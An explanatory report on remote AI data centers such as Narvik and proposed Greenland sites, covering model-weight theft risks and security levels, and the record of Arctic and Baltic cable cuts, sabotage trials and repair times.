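# Remote data centers for frontier AI models: cable cuts, tapping and the security of model weights

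## Remote AI sites, their cables and what there is to protect

A remote AI data center is a site full of AI chips, far from large towns and the main hubs of the internet. Companies build in such places mostly for the electricity. The cloud company Nscale is building one near Narvik, in the Norwegian Arctic, that will run on local hydropower. The power will cost 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 10 cents in other parts of Europe, according to *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers. Promoters want to build another remote data center in Greenland. Such sites connect to their users over long fiber-optic cables, and some sites have very few cables.

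Remote AI sites may also come to hold model weights worth stealing. Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model. A foreign intelligence service might try to steal the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time. Does a site at the end of a long cable protect the weights better or worse than a well-connected one?

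There is no single answer, because people use "remote" for three different properties. A site is remote if it stands far from large towns and network hubs, which is purely a matter of distance. It is cable-dependent if its outside traffic runs over so few cables that losing one or two cuts it off. And it is isolated if its owner has deliberately left out any network connection between the protected system and outside networks, an arrangement that security engineers call an air gap. A site can have any one of these without the others:

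- A campus in Greenland that answered requests from Europe over an undersea cable would be remote and cable-dependent, but not isolated. On every day that the cable worked, an attacker anywhere on the internet could try to get in.
- A campus in the Texas desert can be remote without being cable-dependent, if several long-distance fiber lines reach it from different directions.
- A data center in a city suburb can be cable-dependent without being remote. Its two telecom companies may rent fiber in the same duct under the same road, and then one excavator is enough.
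- An isolated system can sit in the middle of a city. In their draft for the highest level of AI security, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, let the air-gapped network include offices in San Francisco, as long as those offices meet the same requirements as the data centers.
- An isolated system can also be cable-dependent. Suppose two air-gapped sites exchange encrypted data over one private line and have no other connection. Cutting the line stops their joint work, but it gives the attacker no way in.
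- A vault in the desert with no outside line at all would be both remote and isolated. The difficulty is staffing it. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, said that getting frontier engineers to move to the desert would be "extremely hard to pull off".

Of the three properties, only isolation closes the network path to the weights. A cable that is down for ten days a year still works about 97 percent of the time, and a patient thief can use it then.

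### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

A language model's weights, or parameters, are a long list of numbers. The chips multiply the user's input by these numbers, layer after layer, to produce an answer. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. RAND, an American research institute, also assumed in its 2024 report on securing weights that frontier weights reach terabytes and will keep growing.

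The weights are valuable because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but RAND thought the thief might infer it from the weights.

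The owner of a stolen model cannot recall or disable the copy, which is ordinary data and can be duplicated perfectly. Thiergart pointed out that the new holder can also strip out the safety training the developer added before release. According to RAND, this kind of loss had already happened at least once, and arguably twice, to a model that was among the best of its day. Meta's language model spread online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral did so in January 2024.

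The size of model weights helps defenders. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the policy think tank IAPS, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich call weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize terabytes or read them out over the phone, and because so large a file is hard to move unnoticed. By contrast, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some research ideas, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. However much a remote site helps protect weights, it does much less to protect the techniques its engineers know.

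### What protection means, and the five security levels

Security engineers divide protection into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For weights, confidentiality means nobody makes an unauthorized copy. Integrity means nobody tampers with the weights, for instance by planting a hidden behavior. Availability means the people entitled to use the model can use it. Cutting a cable threatens availability, while tapping one (copying the signal without stopping it) threatens confidentiality.

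RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, not integrity or availability, whereas Thiergart and colleagues list confidentiality, integrity and availability as goals. A site could therefore meet the highest of RAND's levels and still go offline every winter.

RAND has five such levels. Each one names the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
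| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups; the top states can run over 100 such operations a year |
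| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

The draft standard defines the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and Thiergart's task force wants labs to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart's own guess in May 2025 was that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Public standards for the buildings themselves are newer still. The US standards agency NIST published a first draft on the subject, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026.

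At SL5, RAND wants the weights kept on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve users, and wants operators to put security well ahead of availability. Staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical production fault. A lab that accepts this rule has already chosen to tolerate some outages for the sake of security, so a week without a cable would worry it less than it would worry a company selling a chatbot.

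Wiretapping is one of 38 methods of stealing weights that RAND lists. The others include bribing staff, tampering with hardware before delivery, exploiting software flaws, armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, so even a site with an ideal cable layout has most of its security work left to do.

### How a site connects

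Data leaves a building as pulses of laser light in hair-thin glass fibers. Equipment sends many colors of light down the same fiber at once, so a single pair of fibers, one for each direction, can carry trillions of bits per second. The light fades with distance, so on land operators put an amplifier in a hut every 80 kilometers or so and power it from the local grid. The cable lies in a trench beside a road or railway, or hangs from a power line. An excavator or a landslide can break it, but a repair crew can usually drive to the spot.

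An undersea cable has the same kind of fibers inside layers of plastic and, near shore, steel armor. Its amplifiers, called repeaters, sit on the seabed very roughly every 60 to 100 kilometers. Equipment on shore powers them by sending direct current at thousands of volts through a copper conductor in the cable. The cable comes ashore at a landing station, the building where it joins the land network. Repairing a break at sea requires a ship.

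To tell whether a site is cable-dependent, one has to count its independent routes rather than its cables. Routes are independent if they share no cable, trench, landing station or other point where one event could break them all. Two undersea cables that come ashore at the same station count as one route at that point, as do two land cables that cross a river on the same bridge. Finding these shared points requires following each line from the data center to a large network hub.

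Satellites can serve as a backup when the main cable is down. A signal takes around a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometers high, and back down. Satellites in low orbit have a much shorter delay, but an ordinary terminal sends only some tens of megabits per second. That is enough for alarms and an engineer's typing, but far too slow for moving training data. A thief could still use the link to copy data out, though 2 terabytes would take a little over four and a half days at 40 megabits per second.

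### What the links carry

Training depends relatively little on the outside link. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data at every step, but that traffic stays on the campus. The incoming traffic is code and training data. RAND repeats a rumor that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes, and a line of 100 gigabits per second can carry 10 terabytes in about 13 minutes. The outgoing traffic is mainly checkpoints, the snapshots of the partly trained weights that engineers save in case of a crash. If the data is already on site, a run can in principle continue through a cable break.

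This changes when one training run spans several sites. The sites have to exchange updates throughout, and a cable break can stall the whole run. The draft SL5 standard makes such training difficult anyway. Systems with direct access to the weights run in a Weight Enclave, the innermost network zone, and each enclave must stay within a single facility. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under that rule.

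Answering users' requests, by contrast, involves little data but depends entirely on the link. A service that produces ten million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token, sends 320 megabits per second before the overhead of packaging and encryption. One modest fiber connection can handle that, though images and video need far more. Light travels about 200,000 kilometers per second in glass, so 2,500 kilometers of cable add 25 milliseconds to a round trip, which few people would notice in a chatbot. But if the link fails, every customer outside loses the service at once. Because answers are so much smaller than model weights, an outgoing data limit, a hardware cap on the bits that can leave each second, is also worth considering.

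To serve a model from a site, the developer must also send the weights there, over the cable or on disks. RAND's SL2 already requires encrypting them in transit.

Remote staff use the least bandwidth, but their sessions are perhaps the most sensitive traffic. Engineers log in from elsewhere to start jobs, install updates and read error messages. Operators also run a separate management network so they can reach the servers when the main network fails. IAPS lists both networks as routes by which stolen weights could leave. A remote site probably relies on such connections more than one near a big city, since fewer specialists live nearby.

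### Narvik

The best-known Arctic project is Stargate Norway, about 200 kilometers north of the Arctic Circle. OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced it in July 2025, with plans for 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and 230 megawatts of capacity, later rising to 520 (ITPro, *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's talks with Nscale ended without an agreement, and in April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips there, in addition to its earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the site. Nscale (2026) plans to deliver the additional chips in 2027.

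Microsoft has since withdrawn as the main customer of a delayed Nscale data center in Britain and passed up an option to more than double its Nscale contract in Texas, according to a November report, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026). The same report still describes Narvik as a joint project under construction.

On August 24, 2026, Epoch AI projected that the Narvik site would have the equivalent of 265,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year, drawing 92 megawatts of IT power, at a capital cost of $3.5 billion. (The H100 is an older chip used as a unit of measure, so the number of physical chips will be much smaller.) Epoch AI, which works from satellite images, company statements and press reports, believed that no building was running yet on July 5. The site may reach that size later than projected. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret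 i Narvik*, reported in September that the builder, Hent, has contracts for three buildings totaling 100 megawatts and plans to finish them in 2027.

It is harder to say whose models will run there. Fenstad names OpenAI as the customer, but this can be true only indirectly, because OpenAI told ITPro that it would get computing power in Norway through Microsoft. Microsoft spoke of serving its customers in Europe. The Narvik site could end up holding the weights of a frontier model, since a provider would need a copy there to answer requests with it, but none of these statements confirms that it will.

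Nscale's announcement and Epoch AI's entry cover chips and power but not the number of fiber routes. Secrecy has surrounded the project from early on. According to Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025), Narvik's councillors learned before one extraordinary meeting only that it concerned an "industrial investment", and they had to sign a confidentiality agreement and hand back the papers afterwards.

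Narvik is on the mainland near the Swedish border, so land fiber can run north, south and east into Sweden. From there, a cable can reach Denmark and Germany over bridges without touching the seabed. Narvik is therefore remote but need not depend on subsea cables. The risk depends on how many of these routes Nscale has paid for and where they run together. Northern Norway has had cable breaks before. Nscale's larger proposal, up to one gigawatt at Hemnes further south, would also be on the mainland. Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, reported that it will get power only if other projects drop out of a full queue for the grid.

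### Greenland

In Greenland, by contrast, any fiber that leaves the island has to cross the sea. In February 2026 Drew Horn, a former Trump administration official, and the Greenlandic businessman Svend Hardenberg partnered on a data center at Kangerlussuaq, a settlement at the head of a long fjord on the west coast. Trapnell reports in *Greenland Could Become New Frontier for Oil and Data Centers* that they plan for its power demand to eventually reach a gigawatt. That is roughly ten times Epoch AI's year-end figure for Narvik.

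The project is still a proposal, and power is the first obstacle. Robert Price, who runs the oil exploration company Greenland Energy, told Trapnell that the cold climate suits data centers but that the island lacks industrial infrastructure and would need an energy supply first. Price has a business interest in developing energy first, but it is hard to see how a gigawatt campus could run on the island's existing infrastructure.

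The backers' case is based on cold air and energy, and Trapnell's account of it includes no cable plan. Greenland's fiber connection to the rest of the world is currently Greenland Connect, an undersea system with one leg to Canada and another to Iceland, and it has broken before. A campus at Kangerlussuaq would need its own link to that system and would depend on it unless somebody lays more cable.

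*EU eyes Arctic cable linking Greenland to Europe amid growing security threats* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU wants an Arctic cable between Greenland and Europe, as part of a secure link to Asia through Greenland and Canada. The EU's reasons are trade, communications and security in a region where the ice is melting. A new cable would help a data center most if it came ashore away from the existing landing stations. If it shared one of them, Greenland would gain capacity, but a single fire or power failure on shore could still disable both cables.

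## Documented cable cuts at remote places

A cut is a physical break in one cable. A partial loss means that a place has lost one of its cables but still carries its traffic over the others, perhaps with no backup left. In a full outage, none of the fiber routes to the outside work, and the place has to rely on satellite or radio links, if it has any. News reports use "cut", "outage" and "cut off" almost interchangeably, but a cut often causes no outage because traffic moves to another cable, and an outage can happen without a cut, for instance when a landing station loses power.

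A data center that answers users' requests could keep working through a partial loss of its connection but not a full outage. The documented cable cuts affected towns, islands, an air base and research stations rather than AI data centers, but those places depend on the same kind of cable.

### Seventeen incidents in the High North

*Ruptures at the Top of the World* (Mikelsaar, 2025), a study for the Estonian think tank International Centre for Defence and Security, has the fullest list of cable incidents in the far north. Mikelsaar, who researches cable networks at the University of Oxford, collected 17 publicly reported incidents between December 2018 and March 2025. The most substantial earlier study she knew of covered three of them.

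She used open sources only, mostly news reports and company notices, and did not consult the companies whose cables broke. She left out the Baltic Sea, which had already received plenty of attention. Her High North is generous and takes in Shetland, Newfoundland and southeastern Alaska, all well south of the Arctic Circle. An annex gives a cause for each incident:

| Cause | Incidents | Where and when |
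| --- | --- | --- |
| Trawling | 3 | Greenland, winter of 2018–19 |
| Sea ice | 3 | Northern Alaska, June 2023, April 2024 and January 2025 |
| Deliberate | 3 | Evenes air base in Norway, April 2024; Newfoundland, December 2023 and December 2024 |
| Unattributed | 7 | Norwegian ocean observatory, April 2021; Svalbard, January 2022; Shetland, twice in October 2022; southeastern Alaska, August 2024 and March 2025; Alaska–Oregon cable, February 2025 |
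| Planned maintenance plus an unattributed break | 1 | Greenland's link through Denmark, December 2024 |

The "unattributed" label covers very different situations. In Svalbard, the police suspected human activity. For the breaks in southeastern Alaska, Mikelsaar doesn't mention that anyone was suspected, and the press may never have reported the cause.

The 17 incidents include three breaks in Greenland in one winter, each counted separately, while four cuts to one cable at Evenes count as one incident. Mikelsaar calls all 17 "outages", but by her own account the Svalbard break did not interrupt service, and the cable that failed in April 2021 served a research station rather than a town.

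Public lists of cable breaks probably exaggerate how much more often cables break in remote places. When a town's only cable breaks, the phones go dead and the local paper reports it, but when one of nine cables breaks, traffic moves to the other eight and the operator may say nothing. The lists are a better guide to full outages, which are hard to hide anywhere. They will miss some military cables, and a company or an intelligence service may know the cause of a break that newspapers report as unexplained.

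Five of the 17 incidents fall in 2024 and none in 2020. The difference may be due to chance or to more activity by hostile ships. But reporters also began watching the seabed far more closely after explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, and that alone would lengthen the list.

Mikelsaar stresses that every incident took place near a satellite ground station, a spaceport or some other facility for watching the polar oceans. This is weak evidence of targeting. As she notes, northern cables often land near ground stations, which need fiber to send their data onward, so almost any break would fall near one. She also matches breaks to facilities loosely, pairing the Greenland breaks with Pituffik Space Base, around 1,000 kilometers up the coast, and the Newfoundland cuts with a spaceport that was still under construction.

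### Greenland

On December 28, 2018, the undersea cable between Nuuk, Greenland's capital, and Qaqortoq in the south broke. It is the middle section of Greenland Connect, so Nuuk still had its link to Canada and the south still had its link to Iceland. In January a second cable, Greenland Connect North, which runs up the west coast from Nuuk, failed near Sisimiut. When repairs began in March, the crew found another break in the same cable, 70 kilometers north of Sisimiut.

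Nobody knows exactly when that last break happened. One break can hide another because technicians find a fault by sending pulses of light down the fiber and timing the echo, which shows only the break nearest the end they are testing from.

In 2024 a court held a ship from a Greenlandic trawling company at least partly responsible for three cable breaks. Trawlers tow nets along the seabed, and the heavy gear that holds a net open can snag a cable. The head of Tusass, Greenland's telecom company, found it hard to believe that three cables could break at the same time and so far apart, and on a map the pattern does look like sabotage. Mikelsaar attributes all three breaks to trawling, which goes a little further than the ruling as she describes it.

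The proposed campus at Kangerlussuaq, inland from Sisimiut, would most naturally connect to the northern cable near the two places where it broke that winter.

Greenland's worst incident happened on December 10, 2024. Tusass was doing planned maintenance on the Canadian leg of Greenland Connect, so traffic depended on the route through Iceland and on to Denmark over the Danice cable. An accident on land in Denmark then broke that route. Tusass reported a "full outage to the outside world" and restored the connections the same day.

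Greenland's eastern cable leg depended on a section on land in Denmark and had no backup while technicians worked on the western leg. Counting two legs would therefore have overstated Greenland's resilience as a data center site. Iceland has other cables to Europe, so Greenland's traffic could in principle have gone around the Danish fault. Presumably Tusass either had no standing arrangement to switch or needed time to do it.

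### Svalbard, Shetland and Alaska

Svalbard, the Norwegian archipelago about halfway between the mainland and the North Pole, has two cables to the mainland, each more than 1,300 kilometers long. On January 5, 2022, one of them lost its signal at a point 130 kilometers from Longyearbyen, the main town. The other kept working, and nobody on Svalbard lost service. SvalSat, the world's largest satellite ground station, sends its data over these cables. Before they came into use in 2003, the whole archipelago shared a 55-megabit-per-second satellite link.

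The two cables also share a landing site at each end, Breivika on the island of Andøya on the mainland side and Hotellneset near Longyearbyen. Equipment at Breivika powers the repeaters on both cables. A fire in the building at either end could cut off Svalbard, so by the strict test it has one route, with a spare cable on the long stretch between the landing sites. The 2022 break was on that stretch.

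Norwegian police found early on that human activity had caused the break. Mikelsaar also cites a report by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that Russian trawlers had crossed the cable before it failed. This suggests the trawlers may have been responsible, but trawlers cross cables wherever they fish, and most crossings do no harm. She does not attribute the break to anyone.

The same NRK report also connected Russian trawlers with the loss of a cable at the Lofoten-Vesterålen Ocean Observatory, a set of underwater microphones and other sensors off northern Norway. The cable stopped working in early April 2021, and investigators found that several kilometers of the heavy cable had disappeared from the seabed. The head of the research institute worried that foreign governments could learn about Norwegian technology from the missing equipment. This is one of the few incidents on the list in which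 an intruder might have wanted the cable itself, and it too remains unexplained.

Shetland fared worse than Svalbard. The SheFa-2 cable connects it north to the Faroe Islands and south to Orkney and mainland Scotland, so its traffic can normally leave in either direction. The northern side broke on October 14, 2022. The southern side broke six days later, before anyone had repaired the first, and residents lost landline, mobile and internet service. Early reports blamed trawlers, but the Shetland Fishermen's Association "strongly refuted" this, and Mikelsaar gives no cause for either break.

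Quintillion's subsea cable in northern Alaska links Utqiagvik to Prudhoe Bay, where it joins a land line running south to Fairbanks. Sea ice damaged Quintillion's network in June 2023, April 2024 and January 2025. Wind and currents push ice floes together into ridges, and in shallow water the underside of a ridge can plow through the seabed and any cable there. The April break took down internet and mobile service in several communities. Ice also keeps repair ships away, and armor or a guard boat does little to stop it. The remedies are to bury the cable deeper or to have a second one.

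Southeastern Alaska has no such ice, but it has few cables. When the Alaska United Southeast cable failed on August 29, 2024, the town of Sitka lost the internet and almost everything that depended on it, which Mikelsaar describes as "apocalyptic". The same cable failed again in March 2025, two weeks after damage to a cable between Alaska and Oregon caused a brief outage. She lists no cause for any of the three incidents.

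### Cuts that people made on purpose

The clearest of the three incidents that Mikelsaar classes as deliberate took place on land. In April 2024 somebody cut the main communications cable of Evenes Air Station, a Norwegian base north of the Arctic Circle that hosts maritime surveillance aircraft. The police described two deep cuts and two shallow ones, and the Barents Observer, a Norwegian newspaper, later reported that the tool was an angle grinder. The shallow cuts suggest a person who started, stopped and tried again, rather than a landslide or an excavator. Mikelsaar names no suspect. The earliest press reports she cites date from August, four months after the event, which suggests that an attack on a military site can stay out of the public record for months.

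The Evenes incident is the closest to the site that Nscale is building, because Evenes shares its runway with the civil airport that serves Narvik. It does not mean that anyone is targeting a data center. But Narvik's land routes have their own weakness, since people can reach a land cable on foot and cut it with a power tool.

The other two deliberate cuts hit an undersea cable between Nova Scotia and Newfoundland in December 2023 and on December 24, 2024. The evidence that they were deliberate is a statement by the cable's owner, the Canadian telecom company Bell, which would know what the severed ends looked like. A deliberate cut is not necessarily an attack, since a fishing crew may cut a cable to free tangled gear. Mikelsaar notes that the second cut came a day before the tanker Eagle S damaged cables in the Baltic, but she offers no evidence of a connection.

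### The Baltic cases

The Baltic is a poor model for a remote site, because many cables cross it and Finland also has land links through Sweden. But ships have damaged so many Baltic cables since 2023 that courts have had to examine intent more closely there than anywhere in the Arctic.

Investigations of recent cable breaks in the Baltic Sea have had different outcomes. In October 2023 the container ship Newnew Polar Bear damaged a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, around the time that a data cable between Sweden and Estonia partly broke. The Chinese government later admitted that the ship was at fault, but not that the damage was intentional. In November 2024 two data cables failed, one between Sweden and Lithuania and one between Finland and Germany. Suspicion fell on the bulk carrier Yi Peng 3, and the investigation was still open more than a year later. When a cable between Sweden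 and Latvia broke in January 2025, investigators first suspected sabotage but later treated the break as an accident.

The Cook Islands-flagged tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometers on December 25, 2024, and damaged five cables, according to *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a legal analysis of the court case. After the first cable failed, the Finnish authorities asked the crew about the anchors. The crew gave false information, sailed on and damaged the other four.

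In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the crew had damaged the cables deliberately. The damage happened in Finland's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea beyond a country's territorial waters where it controls the resources but foreign ships may sail freely. Under Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the sailor's home country may prosecute over a collision or other "incident of navigation" there. The court decided that dragging an anchor across cables was such an incident. Henrik Ringbom, a Finnish professor of maritime law, objected that under this ruling "no one can do anything about it" if the flag state does not care.

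The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed the decision on August 27, 2026, and sent the case back to the district court. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges held unanimously that the alleged crimes took place in Finland, because the damage and its effects on power and telecommunications occurred there, and that the events did not count as a maritime accident under the convention. Almost two years after the event, no court has ruled on whether the three officers acted on purpose. They have left Finland, and it is unclear whether they will ever stand trial.

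A court did rule on intent in the case of the cargo ship Fitburg. Finland seized the ship on December 31, 2025, while it was sailing from St. Petersburg to Israel. The authorities found it near the damaged cable with its anchor chain still in the water (The Insider, *Finnish court sentences captain and boatswain of ship that damaged underwater cables*, 2026). Over several hours, the chain and the shank, the central bar of the anchor, had crossed nine telecom and power cables and a gas pipeline (Perälä, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, 2026). Two telecom cables were damaged. The court also found that the anchor had gone down in Russian waters.

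On November 5, 2026, the Helsinki District Court sentenced a cargo ship's captain to three and a half years in prison and its boatswain to two years and ten months. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026) reports that the judges found both men had acted intentionally as the ship dragged its gear for about 130 kilometers, and ordered them to pay around €1.9 million in damages. Both men deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal, so the verdict is not final.

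Neither ship came close to cutting Finland off. The Fitburg crossed nine cables and damaged two, and others still worked. Only two cables link Svalbard to mainland Norway, so the same damage there would leave neither intact.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's outlying islands are a closer match for a remote site. In February 2023 the Matsu islands, which lie just off the Chinese coast, lost both main cables connecting them to Taiwan. A microwave radio link still worked but carried far less than people needed. *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (Tong, 2026) describes residents struggling to book medical appointments, businesses losing online orders and hotel reservations, and some people buying Chinese SIM cards to pick up a signal near the shore.

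The case shows why "full outage" needs a careful definition. Technically, Matsu never lost contact, because the backup worked. Tong argues that planners should ask whether people can still use the services they need, not just whether some signal remains. A data center running on its emergency satellite link would be in a similar position.

Taiwanese authorities linked the two breaks to Chinese vessels, but according to Tong, public evidence does not establish that Beijing ordered them. In later cases, a Taiwanese court sentenced the captain of the cargo ship Hong Tai 58 to three years in prison in 2025, and prosecutors decided in 2026 not to charge the captain of another ship, the Hai Hong Gong 66. Tong attributes decisions not to charge to insufficient evidence and does not conclude that the ships were innocent. She recommends collecting better evidence and repairing cables faster, since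 a conviction cannot restore a damaged connection.

### Why intent is hard to prove

An anchor that slips because of a worn brake scrapes the same groove in the seabed as one lowered on purpose, and trawl gear damages a cable in the same way whether or not the crew intended it. The damage therefore rarely shows whether a cut was deliberate, except where a person used a tool, as at Evenes. Otherwise, investigators have to work from the behavior of the ship and its crew.

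That evidence tends to be ambiguous. A 130-kilometer drag weakens a claim of accident, because a ship towing its anchor slows down and shudders, and the crew has hours to notice. The defense can answer that bad weather masked the signs or that the crew was careless. The false answers given aboard the Eagle S could point to sabotage, but they could also have come from officers who had realized their mistake and panicked. Most of the suspicious cases can also be explained fairly well without sabotage.

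A foreign crew that cut a cable in the Arctic would be much harder to catch than the crew of the Fitburg, because the authorities would be less likely to reach the ship in time. Finland boarded the Fitburg on the day of the damage, with its anchor chain still in the water, and obtained a conviction ten months later. The Gulf of Finland is narrow and the coast guard watches it closely. Off western Greenland or Svalbard, a patrol vessel may be days away, and the ship may be in another ocean by the time anyone locates the break. In the Greenland trawling case, it took about five years to get a ruling on responsibility, even though the company was local and had no reason to vanish.

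Even a conviction can leave open whether a state ordered the damage, because a court tries only the people charged. The Helsinki judges found that a captain and a boatswain acted intentionally, and that the anchor went down in Russian waters. Judging by the reports from gCaptain, The Insider and Perälä, they did not find that the Russian state gave the order. It may have done so, and a government that wanted to damage a cable would have good reason to use a civilian ship and its anchor, because accidents of this kind are so common.

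### Few cables and many innocent causes

If every incident Mikelsaar calls unattributed was sabotage, and the Danish break was too, then 11 of her 17 incidents, or 65 percent, were deliberate. If none of them was, the share is three in 17, or 18 percent. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because ice, fishing and careless digging explain most of the breaks with a known cause, and nobody has publicly offered evidence of a culprit in the Alaskan cases. But the list is too short and uneven to narrow the range much.

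Seven or eight of the 17 incidents took place north of the Arctic Circle. Ice caused three, trawling caused one or two, and two are unexplained. The only definitely deliberate cut was at Evenes, to a cable on land. So there is no publicly proven case of anyone deliberately cutting an undersea cable in the Arctic, though Svalbard and the missing observatory cable could turn out to be exceptions.

For the owner of a remote data center, the number of cables left after a break matters more than what caused it. Mikelsaar counts only about six public fiber cables in operation above the Arctic Circle. Finland lost cables to passing ships twice in just over a year and stayed connected, but Sitka lost most of its services when it lost one cable. Ice or a trawler can disconnect a site that has only one cable route, just as a saboteur can.

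## How long a site stays cut off

How long a site stays offline after losing its last cable depends mostly on whether the break is on land or at sea. On land, technicians dig up the two ends, fuse in a short spare length and seal the joints in a waterproof case. This usually takes hours, or a day or two if the road is bad. A land fault in Denmark cut off Greenland in December 2024, and the connection came back the same day. Land fiber can reach Narvik from several sides, so Narvik should seldom be offline for long unless somebody keeps cutting the cables.

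At sea, getting a repair ship to the break often takes longer than the work itself.

### The repair, step by step

In ITU's *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026), experts working with the UN's telecommunications agency and the cable industry divide a repair into seven steps:

| Step | Usual time | What makes it longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locating the fault | 1–3 days | Damage that leaks current but lets the light through |
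| Preparing a ship | 3–5 days | Other faults ahead in line, permits, customs |
| Sailing to the site | 2–5 days | Distance; over 10 days in remote areas |
| Recovering the cable | Hours to several days | Deep water, deep burial, earthquakes |
| Splicing | 1–3 days | Bad weather, cables with many fibers |
| Laying the cable back and burying it | 1–2 days | Hard seabed |
| Testing | Under 1 day | Faults in the cable's power supply |

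If nothing goes wrong, these steps add up to somewhere between eight days and three weeks.

Technicians look for the fault from the landing station. If the fibers have snapped, the echo of a light pulse gives the position to within about a kilometer, according to *Strengthening Subsea Cable Resilience Through Protection and Restoration* (Panayamadam, 2026). If only the insulation has failed, there may be no echo, and they have to estimate the position from electrical measurements.

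The ship then loads spare cable that matches the broken one. Manufacturers build each system to its own specifications, so a length left over from another cable usually won't work. Repeaters take the longest to replace, and Panayamadam puts the wait for a new one at 12 to 18 months. Owners normally order spares with the original cable, but an owner who has used them up could wait longer for a part than for a ship.

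Before the ship can start, the owner may need permission from the coastal state. About 98 percent of faults happen in territorial waters or exclusive economic zones, where governments often require a permit.

At the damaged section, the crew drags a hook across the seabed or sends down a remotely operated vehicle to find the cable. They bring up one end, test it, leave it on a buoy and look for the other. Then they cut out the damaged part and splice in a spare length, which has to be long enough for both ends to reach the surface. The ship must hold still for 24 hours or more for each joint, and deck work becomes unsafe in very rough seas.

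Weather delayed a cable repair in Alaska's Aleutian Islands in June 2026. A ship reached the break near Chignik Bay on June 7, and the local telecom company GCI expected service back by June 12 (Stuart-Rasi, 2026, *Crews on site to fix Aleutian fiber outage*). The crew had finished by June 16 (Stuart-Rasi, 2026, *Crews finish GCI fiber repair, restoring full service in the Aleutians*).

### Waiting times by region

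Many repair statistics count the days until a ship starts work, not the days until the cable carries traffic again. The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry body, analyzed 3,053 repairs from 2007 to 2024. The median wait before work started was 8.0 days, but a minority of much longer waits raised the mean to 22.7 days.

The yearly mean has also risen, from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024, although the numbers of repairs and ships changed little. ITU mainly blames permits. The longest delay on record, 947 days, was caused entirely by paperwork, while Britain, which clears repair ships in advance, waited only about 8 days on 2024 data. Since a few extreme cases can move a mean this much, the rise probably reflects very long delays in some waters more than slower repairs everywhere.

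Permits should delay repairs less in the north, because a cable from Greenland to Iceland crosses few jurisdictions and the governments involved want it back in service.

Distance from a repair ship matters more. South Africa has one of the shortest waits in the world, 1.95 days, because Africa's only permanently stationed repair ship is based in Cape Town. ITU estimates that responding to a fault takes 12 to 18 days in West Africa, compared with 3 to 5 in the North Atlantic. Panayamadam puts the average time for a whole repair at 15 days in the North Atlantic and 30 or more in the Asia-Pacific.

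Greenland is a long way from the ships that repair cables. The nearest base ports that ITU lists for the shared maintenance agreements are Portland in southern England and Brest in France. The trip from Portland around the southern tip of Greenland to Nuuk is roughly 3,400 kilometers, which takes more than six days at 12 knots. In practice Greenland has waited much longer, about two months for its northern cable in 2019. Outsiders cannot check whether that was typical, because ICPC (2026) anonymizes its repair data and releases them only in aggregate.

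In January 2022, a volcanic eruption set off an underwater landslide that broke Tonga's only international cable and isolated the country for five weeks, according to *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026). Full restoration took almost 18 months because the cable between Tonga's own islands came back into service much later than the international one. ITU attributes the delay to Tonga's distance, the shortage of ships and hazardous conditions.

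### Waiting for the ice to clear

Quintillion has twice had to wait months for sea ice to clear before a ship could reach a break in its cable off northern Alaska. The first of the two breaks happened in early June 2023, in water only 25 to 30 meters deep. A repair ship reached the spot in late August, after the ice had cleared, according to Quintillion's *Plan of Development* (2025).

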